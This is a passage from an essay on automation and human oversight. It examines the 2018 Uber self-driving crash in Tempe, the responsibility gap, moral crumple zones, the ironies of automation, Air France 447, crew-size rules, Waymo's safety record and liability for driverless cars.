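| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Down |
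| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as Vasquez turned the wheel | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its software waited one second whenever a situation called for hard braking. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. After the second passed, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

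Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

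The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

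### One defendant

Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber before. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert analyze the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

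Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone. One of them told the judge that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

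### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, might have expected nobody to be blamed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for how she uses the machine, and the maker for defects.

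A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules for acting. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and the passenger had no control over it. If no one had enough control over the elevator, it would be unfair to blame anyone for what it did.

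Matthias rejects having a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and writes that if every machine could have an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". But a machine can save work even when experts stay involved. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI cut their readings by almost half. A better objection is that a hurried expert may lack control too.

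The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Uber may not have been able to predict that its software would mistake Herzberg for a vehicle, but people at Uber had decided to have the software discard tracking history and delay braking, and to disable Volvo's system. They could also foresee someone crossing where she did, because Uber's training course used motorized dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers.

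*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a better description. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Writing before Vasquez's conviction, Elish noted how quickly news coverage had turned to the operator. Within days, Tempe's police chief had said that Uber would probably not be at fault and had not ruled out charges against Vasquez.

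In a responsibility gap, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone, other people did have control but the blame goes to someone who had little. A government can close a responsibility gap by deciding in advance who will pay, for example by requiring insurance, even if nobody is at fault. The same rule would compensate the victims in a crumple zone, but to correct the blame, someone would still have to investigate who made the important decisions.

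Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part, because she deserved some blame. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear view of the road, and she broke a rule against using phones that was meant to prevent this kind of distraction. If there was an injustice, it was that the criminal case covered her five seconds of inattention but not the months of decisions that had made it so dangerous.

### The ironies of automation

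Her job was also one that people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from factories, power plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

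The operator's second task, taking over when the machine fails, becomes harder as the machine improves. Operators get little practice, so they lose manual skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. When something does go wrong, the work is likely to be harder than usual. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

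Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and Vasquez had only one second after she looked up.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show is worse than letting one's mind wander because it is deliberate, but Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked.

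Bainbridge's remedies include alarms for rare events and a period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if manual control is impractical. She warned against artificially making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. For the same reason, anyone who plants errors to test insurance reviewers or managers should do so carefully, and should at least tell them afterwards which errors were planted.

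### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Aviation has dealt with these ironies for longer than most industries. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane's computers turned off some of their usual protections. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the crew never completed the recovery. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

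The two junior pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, monitoring systems more than flying by hand. Elish cites a journalist who suggested that deskilling was a major reason for their mistake. But the stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. Airbus had known about the icing and had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish therefore considers these pilots a moral crumple zone too.

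In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues studied which flying skills fade by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a few hand-flown landings may preserve manual control rather than the thinking skills that are more likely to fade.

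American rules address both parts to some extent. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train them in simulators to recover from a full stall, cope with unreliable airspeed readings, and fly departures and arrivals by hand. Those exercises closely match what went wrong on Flight 447. Simulators can't prepare pilots for failures nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

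The rules cover hand flying on ordinary flights in much less detail. The Federal Aviation Administration encourages it, but in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots did it. Medicine is further behind, with no comparable rule requiring endoscopists to practice without AI, despite the fall in detection at the Polish centers.

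### One pilot or two

US airline flights must have at least two pilots. This rule reserves the job for people and, unlike California's laws for teachers, also sets how many must do it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether to relax Europe's equivalent rule. It considered "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise, and a more radical version with one pilot for the whole flight. According to EASA's final report on the idea, manufacturers had proposed the first, arguing that cockpits were already automated enough for the other pilot to sleep.

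EASA's test was whether flying with one pilot would be as safe as current practice. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA concluded in 2025 that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits. Those who want to remove a pilot have to prove that it is as safe, and they haven't done so yet, though this doesn't prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. FLYING's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* lists the questions that EASA wants future studies to examine, including how to detect an incapacitated pilot, replace the cross-checks between pilots, and deal with sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking.

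IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the risks it lists, such as fatigue and small errors that nobody catches, are largely the ones EASA identified.

Flight 447 shows why it is risky to leave one pilot alone during the cruise. The sensors froze then, and a sleeping colleague would have had less than four and a half minutes to wake up, reach the controls and understand a confusing emergency. The captain was out of the cockpit when the trouble began, and couldn't save the plane after he returned. The crash also shows the limits of a crew-size rule. Two pilots were already at the controls, and at times one pushed the stick forward while the other pulled it back, because the Airbus controls didn't let either feel what the other was doing.

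### A second pilot and a second watcher

An airline's second pilot has work to do throughout the flight. While one pilot flies, the other typically handles the radio, reads checklists and calls out anything that looks wrong, and they commonly swap roles on the next flight. Unlike Bainbridge's monitor, each pilot therefore knows the current state of the plane and regularly practices controlling it.

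Someone who only watches gets neither, and adding another watcher may help less than expected. Suppose each of two people misses 20% of hazards. If their lapses are independent, only 4% of hazards will get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and the second misses 80% of the hazards the first misses, 16% will get past both. Giving them separate duties makes their lapses less likely to coincide.

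Uber originally had a second employee in each car, who used a laptop to record unusual events. She wasn't in a position to drive, but she could notice a hazard, and her presence reminded the operator to do her job. When Uber combined the two roles, the remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to record events on a tablet. After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and made the second responsible for both watching the road and recording events. It also installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

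Freight railroads have had a similar argument over crew size. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule that generally required at least two crew members on a train, with exceptions and a way to apply for more. A conductor has duties such as inspecting the train after an unexpected stop and helping when it blocks a road crossing. But the evidence that a second person prevents accidents is thin. The agency had abandoned an earlier proposal in 2019 because it found too little safety data to justify it. Campaigners for two-person crews often cite the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a parked oil train with a one-man crew rolled downhill and killed 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it.

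### Safety operators in cars and trucks

American states mostly decide whether an automated car or truck must have a person on board. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. This resembles Utah's staged approach to prescribing, except that a company can eventually operate without anyone in the driver's seat. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that carry paying passengers in California and Arizona.

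Unions have tried to keep people in heavy trucks. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a trained human safety operator in automated trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. The bills would have reserved a job for a human while letting software drive. The operator would have monitored the software, as Vasquez was hired to do, but for a full shift on a highway.

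Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 but soon put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. Aurora said this observer would not operate the truck and was not necessary for safety. If so, the observer adds little to the trip except the cost of a wage, but if Aurora is wrong, safety depends on someone the company doesn't expect to intervene.

Bainbridge's paper suggests why cars may not need a human crew even if planes do. When a process is easy and cheap to shut down, she writes, the machine can do it. A plane in the air has to keep flying, but a driverless taxi that runs into trouble can usually pull over. Stopping in the wrong place can still block an ambulance. After deciding that they couldn't solve the "handoff problem" of getting an inattentive person to take over in time, Google's designers had the car stop itself instead.

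### The crash record of driverless taxis

The best argument against reserving driving for people is how often they crash. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared human drivers with the company's taxis, which had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They took the human crash rates from police records for the same areas, counted only comparable roads, and adjusted for where in each city the taxis drove. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common.

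An earlier comparison by the company, over 7.1 million miles, found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the taxis and 2.8 for human drivers. At those rates, a law that put people back in control for 100 million miles would cause about 220 more injury crashes. Most would be minor, but that is a lot of harm to accept to preserve driving jobs or driving skill.

Waymo employees wrote both studies, so outside evidence is valuable. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was still 90% when they compared the taxis only with newer cars, which often have automatic braking. This suggests that the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

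The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober professional would probably come closer to the taxis' record. That comparison matters if a law would put a professional at the wheel, but many taxi passengers would otherwise drive themselves. The results also cover only one company on mostly urban streets, so they are weak evidence about another company's software or an automated truck on an icy highway.

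Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. US roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number in 56.7 million miles of average driving is less than one. By the formula used for Utah's prescriptions, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that average.

None of these comparisons measures a driverless taxi against the same taxi with a safety operator. An attentive operator might prevent some of the remaining crashes, but those crashes would be so rare that staying attentive would be even harder than it was in Tempe. An operator might also cause crashes by taking over when the software was right.

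### Answering for a car without a driver

The NTSB is investigating a driverless Waymo car that struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal vehicle safety regulators opened their own inquiry in January 2026. The parties to the NTSB's investigation are the local police and Waymo. Because the car had no operator to blame, investigators can concentrate on the company that built the software and chose where to run it.

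Traffic law has been slower to adjust because police write tickets to drivers. Since July 2026, a California law has allowed police to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice puts the violation on record with the regulator that issues the company's permits, but it is not itself a fine.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the problem Vasquez faced. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company will answer for the system. If the car asks that person to take over, they become responsible only after a transition period long enough for them to respond, so an alert a fifth of a second before impact would not transfer responsibility. The government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.
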